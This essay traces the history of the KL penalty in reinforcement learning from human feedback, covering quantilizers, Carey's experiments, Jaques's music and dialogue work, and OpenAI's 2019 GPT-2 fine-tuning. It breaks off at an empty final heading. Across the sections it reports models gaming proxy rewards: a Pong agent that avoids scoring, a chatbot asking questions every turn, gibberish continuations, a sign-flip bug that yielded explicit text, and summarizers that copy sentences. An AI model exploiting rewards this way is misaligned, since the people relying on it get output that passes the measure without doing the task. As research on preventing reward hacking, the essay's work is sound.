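Some critics thought that the quantilizer restrained an agent in a way that was already familiar and unsatisfactory. In November 2021, the LessWrong user itaibn0 argued that a *q*-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is about 10 bits for *q* = 0.001 and about 20 for *q* = 0.000001.

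The argument works in both directions. In a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 1,000 belongs to the top thousandth. The first of these usually has a number of about 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to write down. A maximizer allowed 10 bits, plus a fixed amount to describe the list, can therefore do as well as the quantilizer. In the other direction, only about 1,000 strategies fit into 10 bits. If the base distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, each of these has a probability of roughly one in a thousand or more, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* does at least as well as the best of them. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by limiting its output and found that approach unsatisfactory, so the critic counted quantilizers as a failure too.

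However, the equivalence covers only how much utility the agents get. A maximizer with 20 free bits may choose any short program, including a harmful one. A quantilizer that starts from human behaviour can choose only things that people might do, and that distribution need not favour short programs. The half of the argument that uses the numbered list is more robust, but there the maximizer picks from samples of the trusted distribution, so its safety still comes from that distribution. The bit count is also the quantilizer's KL divergence measured in bits. It takes little selection to reach a rare action, since twenty yes-or-no choices are enough to single out one action in a million.

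### When the cost bound applies

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where the hidden part of the reward can be positive as well as negative. He writes true performance as *U* + *I*, where *U* is the reward the designer states and *I* is everything left out. The agent has demonstrations by a human whose average *I* is at least −*k*, on the idea that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should at least show it by example. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on what the designer knows about *I*.

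| Knowledge about the hidden reward *I* | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above *b* | A quantilizer | Its expected *U*, minus *k*/*q*, minus *b*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Never below −*b* | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantee is higher | The highest *U* minus *b*, or the demonstrator's expected *U* minus *k* |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | The demonstrator's expected *U* minus *k* |

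Taylor's original case is the top row with *b* = 0, where the stated reward may overestimate an action but never underestimates it. Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can conceal hidden harms in the demonstrations. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer may lose up to 10 units of hidden reward if *b* is 0, and up to 28 if *b* is 2.

When nothing limits *I*, any departure from the demonstrations can be disastrous. A strategy that differs from the human's must take some action more often and another less often. The first might do enormous hidden harm and the second might have an enormous hidden benefit, which would have cancelled out in the demonstrations. The large, unpredictable consequences of ordinary actions pose the same difficulty.

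Quantilization suits a fairly narrow class of tasks. A modest improvement on human performance has to be enough, and everything important has to appear in either the stated reward or the demonstrations. The agent must not make rare, unnoticed benefits rarer. The stated reward also has to rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify the extra risk; otherwise, imitation is better.

### Carey's experiments

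Carey tested the method in three simulated games, each with a stated reward that a maximizer could exploit.

| Game | Stated reward | True performance | Recorded human games | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Duration plus distance travelled | About 3,800 | Leaned forward and fell over |
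| Video Pinball | Game score | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by stated reward, kept the top fraction *q* and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those games. The imitator copied the moves from all the games. The maximizers were reinforcement learning agents trained on the stated reward alone, and the one for Hopper used PPO. Carey reports results for *q* between 0.5 and 0.01, with five training runs for each quantilizer.

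All three maximizers got high stated rewards but performed badly at the real task. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game, including the two where the theory gives no guarantee. Their results against the imitator were mixed. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than imitation, while larger values of *q* made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, although the paper's abstract says quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

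Video Pinball should have been the best case, since its hidden reward is never positive and the cost bound therefore applies. Carey points out that the theory assumes an exact quantilizer, while a real one learns from only a sample of the base distribution and copies it imperfectly. The small amount of training data may also have mattered, since the top 1% of the recordings is about 38 games in Hopper but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. The results are good evidence that staying close to human play prevents the worst exploits. They only weakly support the top-fraction rule itself, because plain imitation prevents the same exploits and did better in two of the three games.

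### Contact with other research

Few people had worked on quantilizers by this time. Besides Taylor's paper, Carey cites one earlier analysis, by Everitt and colleagues in *Reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward channel* (2017). They studied agents that observe false rewards in some states and can always return to states they have left. The cost bound suggests why quantilization might help such agents. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in states with false rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer over states spends at most 10% of its time in them, whereas a maximizer may seek out the state with the most inflated reward and stay there.

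Carey also reports that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017, while working on robotics. They planned with a learned model of the world, and their proxy reward was the performance the model predicted for a plan. Those predictions can be wrong for plans unlike those in the training data, and their remedy was much the same as Taylor's.

Carey compared quantilization with other ways of combining imitation and reinforcement learning, and found that the published algorithms all used a weighted sum of the two. He objected that an agent that always chooses the action with the best weighted sum can suffer unlimited hidden losses, because that action may be very rare in the demonstrations. This criticism doesn't apply directly to the KL penalty, because the exponentially tilted policy doesn't put all its probability on one action.

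Carey doesn't discuss that option. He cites nothing by Todorov or Kappen, nor the 2017 paper in which Jaques and colleagues combined a reward with closeness to a model trained on data. MIRI's announcement presents the quantilizer as a kind of satisficing and doesn't connect it to control theory either. Todorov published the KL objective nine years before Taylor's first post, so the mathematics of the penalty can't have come from quantilization, though her work may have contributed to the reasons for using it.

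## KL control reaches music, molecules and dialogue, 2016 to 2019

Early work that applied reinforcement learning to text generators used no KL penalty. Researchers usually began with a pretrained network. In pretraining, the network continues text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the sentence. Pretraining also doesn't optimize the scores that researchers use to judge whole texts. BLEU, commonly used for translations, measures how many short phrases in the output also occur in a human translation. ROUGE, commonly used for summaries, measures how many phrases in a human summary also occur in the output.

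In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained networks directly on these scores. Reinforcement learning from a random start never worked for them, because a network that picks at random from about 10,000 words at each step almost never writes anything that gets a useful score. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts from a pretrained network. At first, reinforcement learning trains only the last two or three words of each sentence, while next-word prediction trains the rest. Reinforcement learning is then extended a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence, after which nothing in the training keeps the network close to its pretrained version.

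MIXER raised the BLEU score for German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73 and the ROUGE score for summaries from 13.01 to 16.22. Gains on one score didn't carry over to the other. A summarizer trained on ROUGE got 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of a network trained only to predict the next word. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that developers should train on the score they will use for evaluation, which makes sense if the score measures what people want.

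Chatbots have no such score, so Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) designed one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*. They trained a chatbot on simulated conversations between two speakers, with a reward in three parts. One part penalized remarks that were likely to draw a dull reply, such as "I have no idea", and another penalized repetition. The third, with half of the total weight, rewarded coherence, partly through the log-probability of the reply under the original pretrained network, divided by the reply's length. Li and colleagues added this part to avoid replies that are "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent". The log-probability therefore tied the chatbot partly to its pretraining, although they treated it as one rule of thumb among several.

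### A frozen copy of the network

Natasha Jaques spent the summer of 2016 as an intern at Magenta, a Google Brain project on generating music. The team's networks wrote melodies one note at a time, but the melodies lacked direction and repeated the same note too often. Stretches of excessive repetition made up 63.3% of the notes from one network. That network had learned from 30,000 songs, and at each sixteenth of a bar it chose among 38 options: 36 pitches, a symbol for holding the current note and a symbol for ending it.

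*Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes a remedy called RL Tuner, renamed Sequence Tutor in the version presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2017. The team turned rules from a textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint into rewards for melodies that stayed in one key, began and ended on the key's main note, followed a large leap with a move back, and contained short musical ideas that returned later. The rewards varied greatly in size. Each excessively repeated note incurred a 100-point penalty, while a melody whose highest note occurred only once received 3 points.

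Training used three copies of the pretrained network. Two of them formed the usual pair in deep Q-learning, in which one network learns the value of each action and a second, slower-moving one supplies the estimates of future reward. Jaques and colleagues froze the third copy and used it to compute how likely the original network would have been to play each note. This is the role of the reference policy in RLHF. Writing ρ for the frozen copy, the full objective is the expected sum, over all the notes, of

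*r*/*c* − KL(π‖ρ).

Multiplying by *c* gives *r* − *c* KL(π‖ρ), so *c* is the penalty coefficient β. Jaques and colleagues tried several values of *c* and reported results for *c* = 0.5 because they thought those melodies sounded best. Larger values kept the networks closer to the original.

The penalty coefficient of 0.5 was very weak compared with the strongest rule. In the exponentially tilted policy, an immediate reward of −100 divides a note's weight by *e*²⁰⁰, which in practice forbids it. A reward of 3 multiplies the weight by about 400, so the original network still has some influence on which notes are chosen.

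### Three ways to use the copy

The simplest variant adds log ρ, the log-probability under the frozen copy, to the musical reward and then applies ordinary Q-learning. KL divergence is the average of log π − log ρ, so this variant leaves out the log π term. Without that term, nothing rewards variety, and the best policy always picks the option with the highest total. Suppose two notes satisfy the rules equally well and lead to equally good continuations, and the original network plays one 60% of the time and the other 40%. The simplest variant always plays the more common note, while the full KL penalty preserves the 60–40 split.

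For the full penalty, the team adapted Ψ-learning and G-learning, which both replace the ordinary maximum over the next notes with a soft maximum. The Ψ version learns a single quantity that combines *r*/*c*, log ρ and the soft value of what follows, and it chooses notes with probability proportional to exp(Ψ). The G version leaves log ρ out of the learned quantity and instead multiplies exp(G) by the frozen copy's probabilities when it chooses notes, so π is proportional to ρ exp(G). Because G equals Ψ − log ρ, the two versions would give the same policy if both networks learned perfectly.

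Earlier researchers had used Ψ-learning with a prior that changed along with the policy, and G-learning with a uniform prior. Jaques and colleagues instead used a fixed, pretrained network as the prior. They believed they were the first to apply such KL-regularized methods with deep networks to generating sequences.

Jaques also described how the KL term was introduced in a November 2016 post on Magenta's blog, *Tuning Recurrent Networks with Reinforcement Learning*. The reward with log ρ added turned out to be close to the objective of stochastic optimal control, but without the entropy term. She wrote that this "led us to implement" the other two variants. Her account is first-hand and dates from the time of the work, so it is good evidence that the KL penalty entered sequence generation from control theory.

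### Better melodies

The team generated 100,000 melodies with each network and checked them against the rules.

| Measure | Original network | Log-prior reward | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes repeated too often | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the main note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
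| Notes in a short musical idea | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

Repetition, which carried the heaviest penalty, almost disappeared. Melodies with a single highest note became less common in all three variants, probably because the reward for this feature was so small. G-learning did much worse than Ψ-learning on several rules. Since the two have the same optimum, the difference must come from how well the networks learned.

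Jaques and colleagues also trained a network on the musical rules alone to find out what the frozen copy contributed. By the end of training, the original network gave the new network's notes a typical probability of 2.6%, which the researchers regarded as essentially random by the original's standards. All three variants with the frozen copy stayed closer to what the original had learned, and G-learning stayed closest.

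Listeners then compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings in all. They clearly preferred each of the three variants to the original network, and they preferred the log-prior and Ψ-learning melodies to the G-learning ones. They liked the log-prior and Ψ-learning melodies about equally, so in music the full KL term had no clear advantage over the simpler reward. But they never heard the network trained on the rules alone, so their ratings can't separate the benefit of the penalty from that of the rules.

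### Molecules, and a mistaken attribution

For the 2017 version, Jaques and colleagues added a test on molecules. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters, and a network can learn to produce such strings like text. Sequence Tutor raised the share of strings that described valid molecules from 30.3% for the pretrained network to 35.8%. The reward also favored molecules that resembled drugs and would be easy to make, yet the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The paper's text attributes these results to Ψ-learning, but the table labels them Q.

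The network could exploit this reward with trivially simple molecules or long runs of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues added penalties for strings that were shorter or more repetitive than any in the training data. The frozen copy apparently hadn't prevented these exploits, perhaps because KL divergence adds up over the characters of a string, so the total can be small for short strings. If the original network writes a certain string once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that writes nothing else has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the original.

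The experiments in *Sequence Tutor* (2017) were on melodies and molecules, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says, though Lambert's textbook describes the paper as work on dialogue agents and he repeats this in *Lecture 10*. The 2016 version mentions conversation only as a possible application, giving the example of a chatbot that keeps answering "How are you?" with the same question. Jaques turned to dialogue two years after *Sequence Tutor* appeared.

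### Learning from a fixed batch of conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) wanted a chatbot to learn from people's reactions to it. They put more than 40 dialogue models on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a model's response. They then trained new models on this fixed batch, with no live conversations during training, because conversations are expensive to collect. A chatbot that learns from the public as it goes can also pick up offensive behaviour before its developers can test it.

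The researchers computed each reward from the text of the conversation. They counted how often a user typed "ha", how many words the user wrote and how long the conversation lasted. A model trained on emojis in tweets estimated whether the user sounded happy. Other rewards went to responses that stayed close in meaning to the user's message and to responses that asked a question. The question reward was easy to exploit, because a response earned half a point for a question word and half for a question mark.

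Q-learning overestimates values because of the winner's curse, as Fox and colleagues had found, and learning from a fixed batch makes this worse. Suppose that all 20,000 words in the vocabulary are equally good, and that the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The word with the highest estimate will then seem about four points better than it is, and this error will carry over into the estimates for the words before it. An agent that can explore will eventually try the overrated word and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to a fixed batch can't. The errors are largest for words that rarely occur in the batch, so training pushes the model towards those words.

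The researchers used a pretrained dialogue model as a fixed prior and penalized KL divergence from it. The log ρ term favors realistic words, which are more likely to be in the batch. The entropy term helps keep the chatbot from repeating a few stock replies, and the soft maximum in Ψ-learning reduces the overestimation. With *c* set to 2, as in the experiments, a word 1,000 times less likely than another under the prior needs an estimated value 13.8 points higher to be chosen equally often. Overestimating its value by four points would make it 7.4 times as likely as before, so it would still be rare.

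The researchers also guarded directly against the noise by running the network that estimates future reward five times, each time with a different random part switched off, and using the lowest estimate. One version of the chatbot used a weighted average of several dialogue models as its prior.

### Choosing the best of several samples

One of the methods they compared with KL control, batch-constrained Q-learning, was much closer to a quantilizer. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup had proposed it in 2018 for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints. As Jaques and colleagues describe it, the method trains a generative model of the actions in the batch, draws several candidates from that model, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Words can't be adjusted slightly, so their version for dialogue draws words from the pretrained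 prior and keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

Drawing *n* candidates this way approximates a quantilizer with *q* of about 1/*n*, and no word becomes more than *n* times as likely as it was under the prior. In the dialogue experiments, this method got the lowest total rating. Jaques and colleagues explain that the prior limited the words the method could consider but did not affect the value estimates. As training went on, those estimates became unreliable for realistic language, and the method chose almost at random among the candidates.

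This is weak evidence against quantilizers. Taylor assumed a known utility function, whereas here the learned values were the problem. The chatbot also selected each word separately, which weakens the cost bound, as Taylor's number games illustrate. With ten candidates per word and 30 words, a reply could in principle become 10³⁰ times as likely as under the prior. Jaques and colleagues add that the adjustment step they had to leave out may have been critical to the original method's performance.

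### Ratings by people

The researchers put the trained chatbots back on the website and recruited 90 people to talk to them. These raters gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a highest possible total of 35.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several samples from the prior | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.58 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 11.91 |
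| Q-learning with the lowest of five estimates | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.07 |
| KL control, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 13.98 |
| KL control, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | **14.67** |
| KL control, Ψ-learning, averaged prior | **2.60** | 3.47 | 14.44 |

As a group, the three KL-control chatbots did significantly better than the others, though the differences among the three were small compared with the uncertainty. The plain Q-learning chatbot learned to exploit its reward by asking a question in every turn and making every reply the maximum 30 tokens long. It produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The KL-control chatbots wrote more plausible English and became polite and cheerful, presumably because people in the batch had responded well to that.

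The KL penalty prevented most of the damage that reinforcement learning did in the other models, but people didn't rate the trained chatbots' quality any higher than the pretrained prior's. Jaques and colleagues reported this in a footnote, along with the fact that the trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the prior did. They blamed the lack of improvement in quality on the rewards, which covered only part of what makes a good conversation. In the ten best conversations with each chatbot, the Q-learning version of KL control earned the most reward, even though raters had given the Ψ-learning version a higher total rating.

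Among the chatbots trained on a single reward, the one trained on users' sentiment got the highest total, 15.40, compared with 13.00 for the one trained on explicit upvotes and downvotes. Users rarely voted, and Jaques and colleagues concluded that asking people for ratings doesn't scale as well as reading their reactions.

### Rewards that can't be fully trusted

The 2017 abstract gives two reasons for staying near a pretrained model: to preserve what the network had learned from data and to preserve "sample diversity". The 2019 paper adds a third, to reduce the overestimation of values in a fixed batch. This overestimation comes from noisy estimates and would arise even if the rewards were perfect.

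Researchers on both projects also distrusted the rewards. In 2016 Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep the network from settling on "a simple composition that can easily exploit these rewards". They criticized MIXER and similar methods for assuming that a designer can fully specify a task's reward. They wrote that in music and language the true reward is often "not available or imperfect", so a model should learn mostly from data and use rewards to correct particular faults. The 2019 paper warns that in dialogue "trivially exploiting the rewards can actually lead to worse performance".

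Taylor had raised much the same worry a year before the music paper, but about far worse damage. She wanted a bound that holds for every possible kind of hidden harm, because a single action could be disastrous. For Jaques and colleagues, a failure meant a dull tune, a useless molecule or a garbled reply. They could look at the output and patch the reward, as they did with the carbon chains. A penalty on average divergence was good enough, and they didn't try to prove a limit on hidden harm.

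They also trusted the data less than a quantilizer's designer must. The 2016 paper points out that word representations learned from ordinary text carry racial and gender biases, and it recommends hand-written rewards partly to correct what a model learns from such data.

### The literature they cite

Both papers trace their methods to control theory. The 2016 version cites Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for the objective. It also cites G-learning and trust-region methods, and thanks four colleagues for discussions about reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control. Its other references are mostly on music, recurrent networks and sequence training. The 2019 paper presents KL control as a branch of stochastic optimal control and cites the same three researchers. It names TRPO as a well-known example, although TRPO's trust region is centered on the current policy and moves as that policy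 changes.

Neither Sequence Tutor nor the 2019 dialogue paper cites Taylor. This is weaker evidence than the same omission in OpenAI's 2019 paper, because people working on melodies and chatbots had less reason to mention quantilizers, even if they had heard of them. Jaques's account of how her team arrived at the KL term is more informative. She describes moving from a log-probability reward to the control objective that Todorov and Kappen had already published, and quantilization isn't needed to explain that move.

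## OpenAI adopts the penalty for human feedback in 2019

OpenAI first trained agents on human preferences in 2017, in a joint project with DeepMind, and did not penalize them for moving away from a fixed policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in which people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward while people continued to compare clips of its latest behaviour. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

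### Agents that started from random networks

The robots and game players had some regularization, but none of it compared the agent with a fixed policy. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots, can explore too little when the reward changes during training, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted an entropy bonus to keep the robots exploring. They adjusted no other setting of the learning algorithms. The Atari agents also had an entropy bonus. To keep the reward model from overfitting, the researchers penalized large weights, switched off random parts of the network in some tasks and averaged the predictions of several models.

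There was no useful policy to compare the trained agents with, because they began as randomly initialized networks, which choose their actions more or less at random. A KL penalty towards uniformly random choice is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which the agents already had, so a penalty for leaving the starting network would have added little. Recordings of people could have supplied a better reference, but the researchers wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognize without being able to demonstrate it, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

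Christiano and colleagues guarded against a faulty reward model by collecting new feedback during training. When an agent found a way to exploit the model, human judges could evaluate clips of the exploit, and their answers corrected the model. To test how much this mattered, the researchers also trained agents using only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, and some of these agents behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during reinforcement learning. They had seen an agent over-optimize a learned reward two years before OpenAI applied the method to language, and they had dealt with it by collecting more data.

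### A starting point worth keeping

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on both the 2017 paper and the language project. Ziegler and colleagues started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's pretrained language model. Unlike a random network, GPT-2 already wrote readable English, so it was worth keeping the trained model close to it. GPT-2 also assigned a probability to any text, which made the distance between the two models easy to measure.

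The team gave the model two kinds of task. In the continuation tasks, it received an excerpt from a book and wrote 24 more tokens, which had to be either positive and happy or vividly descriptive. In the others, it summarized a news article or a Reddit post in up to 75 tokens. People chose the best of four outputs, and the team trained the reward model on these choices.

The reference policy was a modified version of the pretrained model. For the continuation tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 further on a collection of books. For all tasks, they also lowered its temperature, which shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes about 19,000 times less likely. Because the KL penalty measured divergence from this sharpened model, it discouraged unusual words more strongly than a penalty based on the original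 probabilities would have.

In the modified reward, the penalty for a single text is β times the logarithm of its density ratio, and this penalty can be negative. In the earlier example, a model that starts with an even chance of a courteous or a curt reply becomes courteous 90% of the time. The penalty then subtracts 0.59β from the reward for each courteous reply and adds 1.61β for each curt one, because curt replies have become rarer. The average penalty is 0.37β.

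### Three purposes

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the model from always producing the same output. It also stops the policy from moving too far from the range of texts where the reward model is valid. In the continuation tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because people judged only the style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

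Of the three purposes, keeping the reward model within its valid range is closest to Taylor's concern. In the continuation tasks, the reward covers one aspect of what people want, and the reference model is meant to cover the rest. Quantilizers have a similar arrangement, but Jaques and colleagues had also proposed it for music in 2016. The three purposes therefore fit both possible sources and are weak evidence for one over the other.

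In some runs the team protected the reward model with the 2017 method as well as the penalty, asking people about the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model 19 times during the run. This helped with summaries, where the models trained only on early comparisons were often inaccurate, but made no clear difference to the continuations. It also complicated the software and made the quality of the labels hard to control. Ziegler and colleagues decided to collect future comparisons in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained. A policy that finds an error in a frozen reward model can exploit it until the next batch arrives, so a penalty on drift becomes more important.

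### How far the policy could move

The team set the strength of the penalty in two ways.

| Task | Temperature of the reference policy | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive continuations | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 6 nats |
| Positive continuations | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 10 nats |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.5 | β fixed at 0.1 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.7 | β fixed at 0.03 |

The fixed values are easier to interpret because the team scaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference policy's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An increase of one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty on 10 nats of divergence when β is 0.1, and on 33 nats when β is 0.03. In the exponentially tilted policy, a summary's probability relative to one that scores one standard deviation lower rises by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 300 trillion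 when β is 0.03. These penalties are so weak that a policy at the exact optimum would produce almost nothing but the highest-scoring summaries that the reference policy had some real chance of writing.

For the continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used a controller, a rule that changes β during training to bring the divergence to a chosen target:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

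new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy is at 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step, and 35 such steps double it. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%, which weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model. The controller therefore pushes the policy outwards when it stays too close, so the target is not an upper limit.

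The team introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. Holding the distance fixed removed this problem.

A quantilizer's distance is also fixed in advance, because its divergence is ln(1/*q*). A target of 6 nats corresponds to a *q* of about 1 in 400, and 10 nats to about 1 in 22,000. The controller therefore resembles a quantilizer more than a fixed β does. However, Ziegler and colleagues don't justify either target, or describe the targets in terms of a fraction of the reference policy's outputs or a limit on hidden costs. The descriptive continuations had the smaller target, although nothing suggests that the team considered them more dangerous. Over 24 tokens, the targets average 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

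Labelers preferred continuations from the models trained on 5,000 comparisons to those from the original model 88% of the time for positive text and 86% of the time for descriptive text.

### Comparison with the best possible policy

Nobody knows how good the best policy would be when the reward comes from human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also used a reward from a classifier that they had trained on Amazon reviews. This reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, so they could compute it for any text. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on this reward and compared it with the exponentially tilted policy, which gets the highest possible reward at each KL divergence.

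There are too many possible texts to write down that policy in full, so they drew many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(*r*/β). If four continuations have rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1, the weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 20.09, so the best continuation gets 81% of the total. The average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.5, and the estimated divergence is 0.71 nats.

The team could compute the optimum this way only near the reference policy, where the divergence is small. With *n* continuations for each prompt, the estimated divergence is at most ln *n*, which it reaches when one continuation gets all the weight. Reaching 10 nats takes at least 22,000 continuations for each prompt, and reaching 20 nats takes almost 500 million.

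In that range, the trained policies fell well short of the optimum after 2 million continuations, the amount of training in the main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap. Beyond that range, the policies kept gaining reward, but their text became less natural. So an actual RLHF policy in 2019 differed from the exponentially tilted policy. Its behaviour also depended on how long it trained, so β alone doesn't determine how much it had changed.

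The comparison helps show where the objective came from. The formula for the best policy is the one from KL control, and Ziegler and colleagues state it without deriving it or citing a source. They could easily have added a quantilizer to the comparison by keeping the top fraction of the continuations they had already drawn and scored, instead of applying exponential weights. Researchers who had quantilizers in mind might well have tried this, but the paper contains no such test.

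### Training without the penalty

The team also used the artificial judge to test what happens when nothing keeps the policy near the reference. They trained one model with no penalty and another with only an entropy bonus, and published two continuations from each model for three prompts.

The model without the penalty wrote the same continuation all six times, whether the prompt was about a woman in love, someone's choice of clothes or a plane that had exploded: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The model with the entropy bonus varied its wording and produced strings of adverbs, word fragments and names such as Liam and Chloe, but all six of its continuations contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly". The classifier gave both models an average score of about 8.

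The team had set the entropy bonus to aim for 30 nats, presumably of entropy over the whole 24-token continuation. That is 1.25 nats per token, about as much variety as a choice among three or four equally likely tokens. The bonus produced some variety, but it treated words that fit the sentence the same as words that didn't.

A KL penalty does make this distinction. If the reference policy gives each token of a nonsense continuation a probability of 1 in 10,000, a model that always writes that continuation has a KL divergence of 221 nats from the reference policy. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 22 points, more than the 8 points of reward the gibberish received.

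These samples are evidence against entropy regularization as the immediate source of the penalty. The entropy bonus was the obvious tool for the team to bring from the 2017 project, where it had kept agents exploring, but it wasn't enough for language. The idea of measuring distance from a pretrained model must have come from somewhere else, and Jaques and colleagues had already used it.

### Fluent text for the wrong goal

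During the project, a change to the code caused a failure that the penalty couldn't prevent. The change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have led to incoherent text, because reversing the whole modified reward also turns the penalty into a bonus for leaving natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and the penalty's two reversals apparently cancelled out. The model therefore learned to get the lowest possible ratings while still writing fluent English.

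The labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after training finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

The penalty didn't prevent this because the reference policy could already write such text. Suppose that one continuation in 100 is explicit. A model that writes only explicit continuations, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy, less than half the 10 nats that the team allowed for positive text. A quantilizer with the same reversed ranking would also have failed, because at any *q* of 1% or less it would have written only explicit text. Both methods depend on a reference policy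 that rarely does harm, and a model trained on web pages and books doesn't meet that condition.

The summarization models exploited a weakness in the labeling. The versions trained on the most human data copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying. They had told labelers to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copied ones, and they suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

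Copying made the summaries more accurate. The team checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries. The original text supported every statement in 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries, compared with 6 of each for the model before training. But labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the trained model's summary, so the model had learned little about summarizing beyond which sentences to copy.

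The KL penalty barely discouraged copying, because the model had already done some of it before training. About 10% of its news summaries had started with the first three words of the article, and training raised this to 78%. Raising it to 100%, with nothing else changed, would add about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, which with β at 0.1 is a penalty of 0.23 standard deviations of reward. Because the penalty is strong mainly against text that the reference policy would almost never write, it does little to prevent a fault that is already present in that policy's output.

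### Human feedback without a KL term

Böhm, Gao and colleagues also learned a reward from human judgements of text in 2019, but they didn't use the penalty. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, then used it to train two summarizers.

One of their systems builds a summary by picking whole sentences from the article. The other passes the sentences it picks to a second network for rephrasing. In both systems, reinforcement learning trained only the choice of sentences. The rephrasing network learned from ordinary examples beforehand and stayed the same afterwards. Neither system could learn to write gibberish for a high score, because the reward never affected how it put words together.

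Böhm and colleagues still had to add some restraints by hand. They gave the first system a bonus of half a point for each of the article's first three sentences it chose, an amount they picked by looking at the summaries that different bonuses produced. They stopped the second system when its summary reached 1.2 times the length of the human-written one. With these restraints, the learned reward worked well. Three people rated the second system's summaries of 20 articles at 2.20 out of 3 on average, compared with 1.75 when it was trained on ROUGE.

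So learning from human feedback doesn't always require a KL penalty. OpenAI needed one because its reinforcement learning could change the probability of every token. Jaques and colleagues had trained their music and dialogue models the same way and run into the same problem, so their work was the natural place to look for a solution.

### What the OpenAI team knew about quantilizers

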